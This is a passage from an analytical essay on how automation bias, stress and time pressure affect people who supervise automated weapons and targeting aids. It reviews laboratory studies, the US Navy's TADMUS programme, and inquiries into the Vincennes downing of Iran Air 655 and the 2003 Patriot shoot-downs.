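Automation bias also affects professionals. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots who flew with computerised "glass cockpit" displays, and some of them later remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. This is a concern for any inquiry that relies on an operator's memory. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from a comparison of Airbus and Boeing cockpits that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

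Testing students makes the size of the bias uncertain, but it does not account for the bias itself. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of their age. Experienced targeting officers might do better still, or worse if they have spent years using software that was nearly always right.

The simulated stakes could also distort the results, since nobody in these experiments killed anyone or faced a court martial. Real responsibility might make people check recommendations more carefully, while fear and fatigue might make them check less carefully.

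The error rates in these experiments were artificial. Skitka's aid was wrong or silent on 12 events in 100, Holbrook's robot disagreed at random, and Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was right. No armed force would knowingly buy targeting software as bad as Holbrook's robot, so the robot's effect on accuracy exaggerates the damage usable software would do. But errors far rarer than one in ten should be harder to notice, so the experiments may overestimate the share of mistakes a reviewer would catch in real use.

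The tasks are also much simpler than targeting. Participants had one picture and a few seconds, while a staff planning a strike may have hours, several sources of intelligence and a lawyer. This is a reason to expect the staff to check more effectively, provided that they use the time and that their sources do not all pass through the same software. The experiments show that automation bias is real and common, but an armed force cannot rely on their results to plan for the share of machine errors its own reviewers would catch. To measure that share, it would have to insert known errors into realistic exercises and count how many its reviewers stop.

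### What reduces the bias

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, another learned that they must, and a third learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants in each group also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

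Teaching people about the errors was the only remedy that worked. Students given ordinary training followed 3.84 of 6 wrong instructions, those told to check followed 3.31, and those taught about the errors followed 2.59. If the same rates held for 100 wrong targets, teaching reviewers about the errors would cut the number approved by a third, from 64 to 43. That is a worthwhile gain, but it leaves far too many mistakes for anyone to rely on the reviewer alone.

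Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member made a measurable difference, though both are obvious measures for a government to require. Two people may each leave the checking to the other, and people soon stop noticing a word that appears beside every instruction. The second crew member, a student, also had arithmetic problems to solve, so the result may not apply to a colleague whose only job is to look for mistakes. None of the remedies reduced omission errors. Reviewers can learn through training to question a recommendation, but they have none to question when the system fails to give an alert.

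Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would have to answer for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Careful people may both check more and feel more accountable. If so, an armed force could more easily select people who feel accountable than order people to feel that way.

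Many designers recommend that people decide before they see the machine's answer, so that it cannot shape their first impression. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which "cognitive forcing", steps that make people think before accepting advice, reduced overreliance on AI in planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's participants all decided first and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. No group saw the advice first, so we cannot tell whether deciding first helped a little or not at all. Deciding first does leave a record of the person's own judgement, which would let a supervisor see how often people abandoned it after seeing the machine's answer.

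Displaying the machine's uncertainty might help people who know how to use that information. The closest these studies came to testing this was labelling an adviser as either well tested or still in testing. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser, while the matched civilians switched at almost the same rate for both (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Such a label describes the system in general, but a targeting officer also needs to know how uncertain the machine is about a particular truck. A wrong confidence figure could mislead people who have learned to take such figures seriously.

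Explanations are a less dependable remedy than they sound. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation written by the system also directs the reviewer to the evidence the system used, so it will not mention a clinic that the system overlooked.

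If Horowitz and Kahn's curve is right, general education about AI could make matters worse before it makes them better, because a short course might turn wary novices into confident beginners. Their survey didn't test this, since it compared different people at one moment rather than following anyone through a course. CSET recommends qualification standards for users' understanding of a system, which would at least show whether a course had taught people enough.

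People who have used a machine for a time may not regain independent judgement when it is taken away. In one of the three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost access to it, and the errors did not fade over successive trials. The bias also spread to ambiguous cases. A reviewer who has spent months with one targeting system may therefore be a poor judge of its recurring mistakes, and an armed force that wants an independent check would do better to use someone who has not worked with that system.

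Designers can also leave some decisions to people from the start. Cummings and Guerlain examined which steps in controlling the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk missile software should take over, and thought it equally important to identify those it should not. For a targeting staff, that could mean software that gathers pictures and phone records but does not label a truck as a target. An officer would then have to reach her own conclusion, which takes longer than pressing "accept", so a staff that has to clear a target every ten seconds could not work that way.

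## Studies of stress and time pressure

Debates about weapons tend to use "stress" for several problems that need separating because they have different remedies. Time pressure means having less time than a task seems to need, as when an officer must clear a target every ten seconds. Workload is how much a task demands at once, and it can be high without a deadline. Fear comes from danger to oneself or one's comrades, and fatigue from long hours or lost sleep. Moral strain is distress at killing or at having to choose between bad outcomes.

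Stress and time pressure often occur together. *UAV Reliability and Time Pressure Effects on Performance and Workload* (Liu and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which time pressure raised drone operators' workload and lowered their performance, especially on tasks that were already stressful. According to the theory in *Vigilance, Automation, and UAS Operation* (Wohleber and colleagues, 2018), quiet watches also tire operators, because sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource. Shorter shifts would remedy this fatigue, but giving operators more time per decision would not.

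The table shows how these strains typically fall on three jobs, though missions vary.

| Strain | Missile-defence crew | Remote drone operator | Targeting analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Severe, for seconds or minutes | Low on most of the watch, high when a target is about to move | Mostly set by commanders |
| Workload | Jumps when several missiles arrive | Light for hours, then suddenly heavy | Grows with the queue of targets |
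| Fear | High, since the crew may die | Mainly for troops on the ground | Low |
| Fatigue | Long watches with few alarms | Shift work and long surveillance | Hours of repetitive review |
| Moral strain | Mainly the risk of hitting an airliner | Watches people for days and sees them die | Approves many deaths seen only as data |

Surveys do not show an exceptional rate of illness among drone operators, whose moral strain has drawn the most attention. The US Air Force psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 drone operators and reported in 2014 that 4.3 per cent had symptoms meeting the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10 to 18 per cent of troops returning from deployment. Some operators may hide symptoms to protect their careers. A rate of illness also does not measure whether a distressed operator judges the next target worse.

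### How strain leads to errors

Suppose an officer on a warship is watching a dozen radar contacts when one turns towards her. Her attention narrows to whatever seems most important, so she follows the contact's speed and range and stops looking at the display that shows its radio signals. This helps her ignore distractions if speed and range are the right things to watch, but she could miss radio signals that would have identified the contact as an airliner.

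In a 2016 meta-analysis, Grant Shields and colleagues found that acute stress impaired working memory, which holds the few facts a person is using at the moment, and the ability to switch between ways of thinking. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that officers in US Navy simulations recalled contact 7003 as 7033, or remembered a climbing aircraft as descending.

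The officer has fewer facts in mind, so she considers fewer explanations and responses. The psychologist Giora Keinan showed this in 1987 by giving students multiple-choice problems under threat of electric shocks. The threatened students more often answered before looking at all the options, and went through them less systematically. The officer then does what she has practised most, which is useful in a familiar attack but dangerous in an unfamiliar one.

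A machine's recommendation can act as an anchor, a first answer from which people adjust as they think. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, suggest that people in a hurry stop adjusting sooner and so end up closer to the machine's recommendation. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that high stress can shift people from deliberation to intuition when they decide whether to rely on a machine. Researchers have mostly tested these steps one at a time, so the full sequence is a reasonable inference that has not yet been established.

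An armed force can't work out how much pressure would keep an operator alert from the popular curve relating stress to performance. The curve is shaped like an upside-down U, with performance best under moderate stress. It goes back to a 1908 experiment in which Robert Yerkes and John Dodson used electric shocks to teach mice to choose between two boxes. Medium shocks worked best when the boxes were hard to tell apart, but when they were easy to tell apart, the mice learned faster as the shocks grew stronger. This experiment on mice learning from punishment does not support a general law about people under stress. The curve is also hard to test, because a researcher who cannot measure in advance where a person stands on it can fit almost any result to it afterwards.

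### Time pressure and decision aids

Time pressure can improve people's results when they have a reliable automated aid. Rice and Keller reported in 2009 that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, they followed the aid more often under time pressure and matched or beat it, but the paper found this benefit only for targets that were hard to find. In a simulated search for targets from a drone, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) found that time pressure made people depend more on the aid whether or not it was reliable. Their results improved with a reliable aid and got worse with an unreliable one.

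Suppose an aid judges 95 of 100 pictures correctly. A reviewer with plenty of time overrules ten of its correct judgments and one of its wrong ones, and ends with 86 correct. A hurried reviewer who accepts every judgment gets 95 correct. He scores higher only because he has stopped checking, and he misses all five of the aid's errors.

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage, with or without an aid. In the experiment where the aid gave its advice first, the shorter time harmed performance both with and without the aid. In the experiment where people inspected the image before getting the advice, the shorter time harmed only those working without the aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people working with the aid mostly did worse than the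 aid alone.

Swaroop and colleagues measured how often people copied bad advice from an AI. They asked 316 members of the public to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a correct but inferior one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Some participants saw timers that urged them to finish each puzzle within a minute. An inferior medicine earned half marks, so the scores below are average marks out of 100.

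| | Flawed advice copied, no timer | Flawed advice copied, timer | Score, no timer | Score, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 66 | 51 |
| AI advice first | 41% | 59% | 77 | 74 |
| Own answer first, then AI advice | 36% | 44% | 79 | 76 |

The timer caused people who saw the AI's advice first to copy far more of its flawed answers. But the AI also raised the average score by 23 points with the timer, compared with 11 without it, so an armed force that looked only at average scores would conclude that its operators were coping well.

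Working faster also increases the number of errors in a shift. People who saw the advice first took 76 seconds per puzzle without the timer and 41 with it. At those speeds, someone working for 20 minutes would copy fewer than three flawed answers without the timer and about seven with it, because they would complete more puzzles and copy a larger share of the bad advice.

Holbrook's simulated drone strikes did not settle whether deciding before seeing the machine's answer helps. This experiment suggests that it does under pressure, though it added about 14 seconds per puzzle. Swaroop and colleagues also cite work by Cao and others in which people usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider their own first answer after seeing the AI's. Time pressure may favour whichever answer a person has first, whether it is their own or the machine's.

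In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off. People who had worked under time pressure kept their hurried habits when the timers were off. If the same happens in a headquarters, staff who have spent a week approving urgent targets may also rush through planned ones.

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues had 36 cadets and officers in Brussels play drone operators with either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with and without AI advice. In the difficult cases, an attack would kill enemies but put civilians or infrastructure at high risk, while holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants attacked in 60 per cent of these cases, compared with 96 per cent of the cases where an attack was clearly justified and 2 per cent of those where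 it clearly was not. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of time or advice on how often participants attacked.

On a scale from −100 to 100, participants' average rating of how responsible they felt fell from 75 to 69 when they had AI advice, and from 73 to 71 when they had 4 seconds instead of 15. These small drops give some support to Schwarz's fear that operators stop seeing themselves as the ones who decide. Salatino and colleagues do not report how often the advice was wrong or how often participants followed it, so the unchanged rate of attacks doesn't show that the officers checked the advice well. They cite a study by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds instead of 25.

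### The US Navy's programme on decisions under stress

After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). It was meant to help officers make better decisions by changing their displays and training, and it left the decisions with them.

Morrison and colleagues designed displays that reduced how much officers had to remember. One plotted a contact's height and distance over time, so that an officer did not have to recall whether it had been climbing. Another showed which planned actions the crew had taken and which were due. A third listed the evidence for and against the current view of a contact, and the assumptions behind that view. An officer who thought an aircraft was hostile might see that she was assuming it carried a weapon, and could send a friendly aircraft to check.

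Eight expert teams tried an early version of the new displays in a simulator. Each team played two scenarios with the displays and two without, all with many ambiguous contacts. With the displays, teams identified more of the critical contacts early and midway through the scenarios, but not at the end, when the threats may have been obvious anyway. They were also more likely to defend the ship in time and talked less to exchange basic data.

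This is useful evidence that better displays help people under pressure, but weaker evidence that they protect civilians. Although the officers rated the list of evidence highly for avoiding attacks on neutral aircraft, the experiment measured whether teams noticed and countered threats, not how often they fired on something harmless.

TADMUS also trained teams to share information before anyone asked for it. Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, describes a version in which the officer directing the fight regularly told the team how he saw the situation. The others then reported only what did not fit his account, and learned to take over work from an overloaded colleague. Green concluded that the training was effective, but he found no conclusive effect of stress level on performance. Either trained officers cope well with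 stress, or the simulated "high-stress" scenarios, in which nobody could die, were not very stressful.

The last experiment combined displays and training. *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) describes 96 naval officers in 16 teams, half of which had both, and cites an analysis showing that the combination improved decisions. However, the researchers could not assign teams at random. A plan for the experiment, *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith), also gave the trained teams two days and the others one, so some of the benefit may have come from extra instruction of any kind.

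According to the same plan, the full TADMUS training would have taken about 12½ hours. The researchers cut it to about five and a half by keeping the lessons on decisions and teamwork and dropping stress management as a priority. The programme therefore best supports the fairly ordinary advice that crews do better when the display keeps information they would otherwise have to remember and colleagues tell them what they have missed.

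### Experts who decide quickly

Considering only one option isn't always a sign of strain. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions and found that they rarely compared options. A commander typically recognised a fire as a familiar kind, thought of the usual response, imagined carrying it out and went ahead unless he saw a problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. Klein and Wright (2016), in *Macrocognition*, trace such models, which came from fieldwork rather than the laboratory, to the mid-1980s.

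In one of Klein's cases, a lieutenant was fighting what looked like a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot and the fire was too quiet. He ordered his men out without knowing why. The floor collapsed soon afterwards because the fire was in a basement he did not know existed. He had recognised that the fire did not fit the usual pattern, and deliberation would probably have taken too long.

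Naval officers work in much the same way. Morrison and colleagues cite an analysis in which 87 per cent of the exchanges used to assess a situation involved matching events to earlier experience. The officers chose 94 per cent of their actions by recognising a tactic that fitted the rules of engagement. This suggests that fast decisions are not always thoughtless. But the figures don't measure how often the officers were right, and recognition saves time only if the first match is good. In simulations, some officers kept their first view of a contact whatever they learned later.

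In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who was far more sceptical of intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those cues. Without these conditions, people can gain confidence from experience without gaining skill.

Missile-defence crews come closest to meeting these conditions. Missiles follow the laws of physics, and a crew can fight hundreds of simulated attacks and see the result of each immediately. But real attacks are rare, and the enemy changes tactics to defeat the patterns the crew has learned. Simulator training also teaches a crew to recognise an unusual airliner only if the simulations include one.

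A drone operator sees an explosion immediately but may never learn who died in it. A targeting analyst often gets even less feedback. If software labels a vegetable seller's truck a supply vehicle and a strike destroys it, the staff may record a success, and the analyst learns to trust the software's labels.

Both also need to recognise when the machine is wrong, a separate skill that they get little chance to practise when the machine is reliable. Exercises with planted errors could provide that practice if operators learned afterwards which errors they had missed. An armed force needs such exercises anyway to measure its reviewers' performance. Without them, an analyst's years of experience are poor evidence that her quick approvals resemble the lieutenant's order to get out.

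### Human frailty as an argument for machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the late 2000s that if people judge badly under stress, a weapon that feels none might do better. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain. It doesn't panic or take revenge, and its designers can keep it from discarding evidence that contradicts its expectations. Arkin cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were more likely to have done so. He claims only that future robots could outperform soldiers in some narrow situations, not that current ones can.

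Heller broadened the argument in a 2023 article on the idea of "the human" in this debate. He says that autonomous weapons should be compared with real people, who are biased, tired and afraid, and he expects machines to comply with the law of war better than people do. In his view, critics instead compare the weapons with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on sound judgement, although decades of psychology suggest that no such soldier exists.

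This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that adding a person automatically makes a weapon safer. Rieger and Manzey's luggage-screening study supports it, since person and aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone. But the argument fits some jobs better than others. Arkin's survey was of troops in a war zone, many of whom had reason to be afraid and angry. A targeting analyst in a headquarters is in much less danger. If the force's own schedule overworks her, her commander can give her more time or more colleagues, so the resulting frailty is a weak reason to replace her.

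Better average accuracy also doesn't guarantee control. Suppose a crew wrongly attacks 5 of every 100 harmless contacts and a machine wrongly attacks 2. If both of the machine's mistakes are attacks on airliners climbing out of one particular airport, a commander who doesn't know about this pattern cannot prevent them, and every ship with the same software will repeat them.

Critics still have to justify the crew's three additional mistaken attacks. If they value human control only because it protects civilians, they should prefer the machine once realistic tests have established its advantage. Otherwise, they must explain why control in itself is worth those deaths. Schwarz's reason would be that a person should decide to kill as a moral agent, but a terrified crew with eight seconds to decide may not be able to do that either.

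Accuracy can also add to control, since a weapon that reliably holds fire near civilians partly meets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition. A commander who knows how reliable the weapon is can set its limits beforehand, while rested and unafraid. Human weaknesses such as fatigue and fear are therefore a better reason to have people decide earlier, in calmer conditions, than to take the decision away from them.

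Arkin also designed an "ethical governor", software that blocks a robot's attack if the attack would break programmed rules. An armed force could use the same idea to check its operators, by letting the software block a strike but not start one. This could protect against an exhausted analyst's mistakes, but only where the software could recognise a clinic or a school. If it wrongly stopped a ship from firing at a missile seconds away, the crew could die.

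## Investigations of air-defence accidents

Air-defence crews have the longest record of supervising fast, partly autonomous weapons with lives at stake, dating from the 1980s. When a crew kills the wrong people, investigators can sometimes compare the machine's recordings with what the crew believed. In 1988 a US cruiser destroyed an airliner that the ship's computers had tracked correctly. In 2003 US Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft because the people in charge acted on incorrect computer output.

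### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers, displays and missiles. Aegis can be set to fire by itself unless someone stops it, but that morning the captain, Will Rogers, had to turn a key to launch a missile.

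Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the next minutes from the ship's data tapes, radio recordings and testimony. The distances below are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | Aegis data on the airliner | In the ship's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
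| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The crew sends the first radio warning and gets no answer |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports an F-14 fighter; one of the ship's guns jams |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that this may be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge it |
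| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, reports begin that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Five seconds into the minute, Rogers turns the key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits, and all 290 people on board die |

The plane was first labelled an assumed enemy because the task force had a standing instruction to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as one, whatever it was doing. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.

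The F-14 report came from a misleading display. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio query, and an aircraft replies with a code. Flight 655 replied only in Mode III, which any aircraft can use, but the supervisor saw a Mode II code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the plane as it left Bandar Abbas, and for almost 90 seconds his indicator kept picking up signals from the airfield instead of following the plane. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, with unusual atmospheric conditions carrying the signal to the ship. The main Aegis computers never linked the code to the airliner.

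Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote when he endorsed the inquiry's report that Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people had to make that judgement. Aegis did have the correct height, speed, course and code for the plane, and the crew could have worked out from these that it was probably an airliner. CSET writes that Aegis identified the plane as civilian, which the inquiry does not support.

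The crew came to believe the aircraft was diving at them. Until 06:53:45 the captain received correct ranges and altitudes. Then the tactical information coordinator, who reported on aircraft over the ship's internal circuit, began to call out falling altitudes, although his console would have displayed a steady climb. Fogarty suggests that he may have read out ranges, which fall as an aircraft approaches, and others took them for altitudes, or that he may have confused the two himself. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking his own console. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew and trusted.

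The ship's large screens made this mistake easier to make because they could not display altitude in real time, so the crew had to read it from a small panel on a console. Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens and redesign the displays for rapid decisions. The crew's mistake contradicted correct machine data, but the data were badly presented, and the mistaken F-14 identification began with someone trusting a machine's display too much.

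### The captain's time and the crew's stress

How long Rogers had to decide depends on where the count begins. The ship detected the plane 7 minutes and 5 seconds before his decision. Rogers himself knew of it for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds. He therefore first heard of it at about the time of the F-14 report, and probably never thought of it as merely unidentified. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers actually had less than a minute to decide.

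Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had picked up no radar signals from the plane. With the plane flying at about 380 knots, waiting gave him more than a minute of extra time to decide. He was mostly occupied with the gunboats and the jammed gun during that time, and the false reports that the plane was diving reached him near the end of it. Nobody used the longer decision window to check the plane's altitude.

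Because the witnesses' accounts did not match the tapes, Fogarty asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. From their analysis, he concluded that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". The report uses the term "scenario fulfillment" for this process. Once the coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14 attack, he may have unconsciously rejected any information that did not fit.

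This is plausible but hard to test. The specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and the main evidence of distortion was the mismatch they had come to explain. The tapes do record some confusion. One operator pressed the button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar, while the officer who had to authorise it kept pressing "engage" before he had selected a weapon. But that officer was new to the post and had qualified only through on-the-job training, so inexperience may explain as much of the confusion as stress does. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to sit beside him as an adviser, and Crist thought this had removed a second check on reports.

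Crist also suggested testing crews under peak overload in simulations, and the Navy's TADMUS research followed the accident.

The two senior reviewers disagreed about whether a correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft climbing at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and the contact would have remained an assumed enemy even without the F-14 report. If Crowe is right, the instruction that made it an assumed enemy, written long before the flight, did more damage than the misread altitude. Crist ordered a correction to the instruction. Constraints set in advance can also fail, since a commander who defines a broad category leaves the crew to prove that a contact is harmless.

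The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same plane. Its captain judged the plane no threat because it would not pass close to his ship, it emitted no suspicious signals and an F-14 had little ability to attack ships. Two of his crew thought it was carrying pilgrims. People could therefore interpret the evidence correctly at the time, although the plane was not heading for Sides and the ship was not in the gun battle.

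### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Patriot is the US Army's air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode it classifies and ranks threats, and an operator must approve each attack. In automatic mode it attacks unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado descending to its base, killing both airmen. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, heading straight for them. They sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's board of inquiry, found that the crew had complied with its rules for self-defence.

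The board traced the classification to criteria in Patriot's computer that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The criteria were so broad that a landing Tornado met them, and the board thought they should have matched the known Iraqi threat much more closely. The IFF query failed because the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.

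The crew could also get little help from others. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was largely on its own, not that the weapon fired by itself. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would probably have recognised the Tornado as friendly.

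Waiting would probably have worked as well, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to fire early, to trust the system, and to recognise general threats rather than false alarms. This training was understandable, because a crew that waited might have died if the symbol had been right. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

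*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the second shoot-down resulted partly from a safeguard. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status, which gave people a chance to check each target again.

Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the radar, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, and commanders had added this step so that a person could prevent an attack. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so his order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot. The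 director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot.

In response, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, withdrew the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley observes that this in effect removed Patriot from combat, because the Air Force often could not approve a shot at a ballistic missile in time. No more missiles came, so the coalition never found out what harm the restriction might have caused.

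### Why Patriot crews became poor supervisors

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the two accidents. He traces the problem to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where nearly anything on the radar would be a target and people would accept very high risks. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly aircraft. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an attack other than by stopping it.

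When the US Army fielded the Patriot missile system in 1984, it initially told units not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each step. The Army was pleased with the results, although there were anecdotal reports of near misses on friendly aircraft. It then reduced the training and experience of its crews, apparently assuming that a more automated system needed less skill from its operators.

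Hawley argues that an operator who fires the weapon himself practises all day, whereas a supervisor mostly watches and loses his feel for the system, but still has to understand it well enough to notice a rare mistake. An Army general described the supervisor's job to Hawley as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute the crew has to rebuild its situation awareness before it can judge anything. Patriot training had been reduced to set drills, which prepared crews for the attacks they rehearsed but not for a friendly aircraft that looked like a missile.

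Hawley had written much of this in an unpublished 1992 paper, and after the accidents a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. His account is therefore more than hindsight, although it is also about his own neglected warning. He claims only that his field can predict the kinds of error crews will make, not how often or when.

His remedies are hard to reconcile with his diagnosis. He wants crews to learn from hard cases when to trust the system, and he wants the Army to keep them in the job for longer. Yet he also writes that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If so, better training should reduce errors, but not to a level anyone could guarantee. Later events are consistent with this. The Army added false classifications to its training and taught crews to question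 the computer, but similar incidents still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script.

He does not conclude that people should approve every shot. He thinks that against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, operators who trust the system too little could be as dangerous as those who trust it too much.

### Whether doctrine and training explain the difference

CSET compares Patriot with Aegis because both can classify contacts, recommend attacks or fire unless somebody intervenes. In CSET's view, the systems differed in how the Army and the Navy used them. Army guidance of 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy had several trained sailors identify each contact even when Aegis could do so alone. CSET concludes that the Army biased its crews towards the machine and the Navy towards human judgement, and that each bias led to a different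 kind of accident.

This is convincing for the Tornado, because the RAF's board and Hawley both found that the Army had taught its crews to trust the system. CSET adds that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong target. The Tornado shootdown was probably one of them, since the Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile. If so, the operator's approval was a real step in the procedure but added almost no human control, as with the button-presser in Article 36's example.

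Doctrine explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well. The director misunderstood what his order would make the computer do, more than he deferred to it. A crew with a healthy distrust of automation could have made the same mistake about the computer's mode.

The explanation is weakest for the Vincennes. CSET's evidence of the Navy's scepticism includes a training manual that warns sailors about faulty IFF equipment, but the manual dates from 1991, three years after the accident, so it cannot have influenced the crew. The adviser never looked at the Aegis data, because he trusted his colleagues, and the crew did not weigh the data and reject them. The adviser might have done the same if the Navy had taught him to trust Aegis completely.

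One Navy accident and two Army shoot-downs, fifteen years apart and involving different threats, cannot settle the matter, but they do rule out some simple advice. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data, so an order to trust the machine might have saved Flight 655, but the same order contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

The Vincennes crew and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also both treated silence as a sign of hostility, which had little to do with how far they trusted automation. Flight 655 did not answer the radio, perhaps because its pilot was busy with air traffic control, and the Tornado's IFF had failed without its pilot knowing. The Navy's 1991 manual still told sailors to assume they faced an enemy if they were short of time and had no correct IFF reply. That may be the right rule for a ship that would otherwise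 sink, but it shifts the risk to anyone whose radio is off or whose equipment has failed. An independent source of information would have reduced this risk in both cases, whether a glance at another console on the Vincennes or a working link to headquarters for the Patriot crew.

### A low standard set by practice

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), international security scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued the automated functions of 28 air-defence systems and examined well-known failures, including those of the Vincennes and Patriot. They argue that armed forces automated more and more of the work over several decades, leaving operators with too little understanding, awareness and time to play more than a minimal role. In their account, this minimal control became normal because states kept using the systems and treated them as unproblematic, although nobody at the United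 Nations or elsewhere had decided it was enough. It now makes equally limited control seem acceptable for newer weapons.

Hawley writes that for about 20 years, US air-defence systems had to remain under "positive human control", a requirement that nobody clearly defined. Officials were confident that the systems met it, even where human control meant little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

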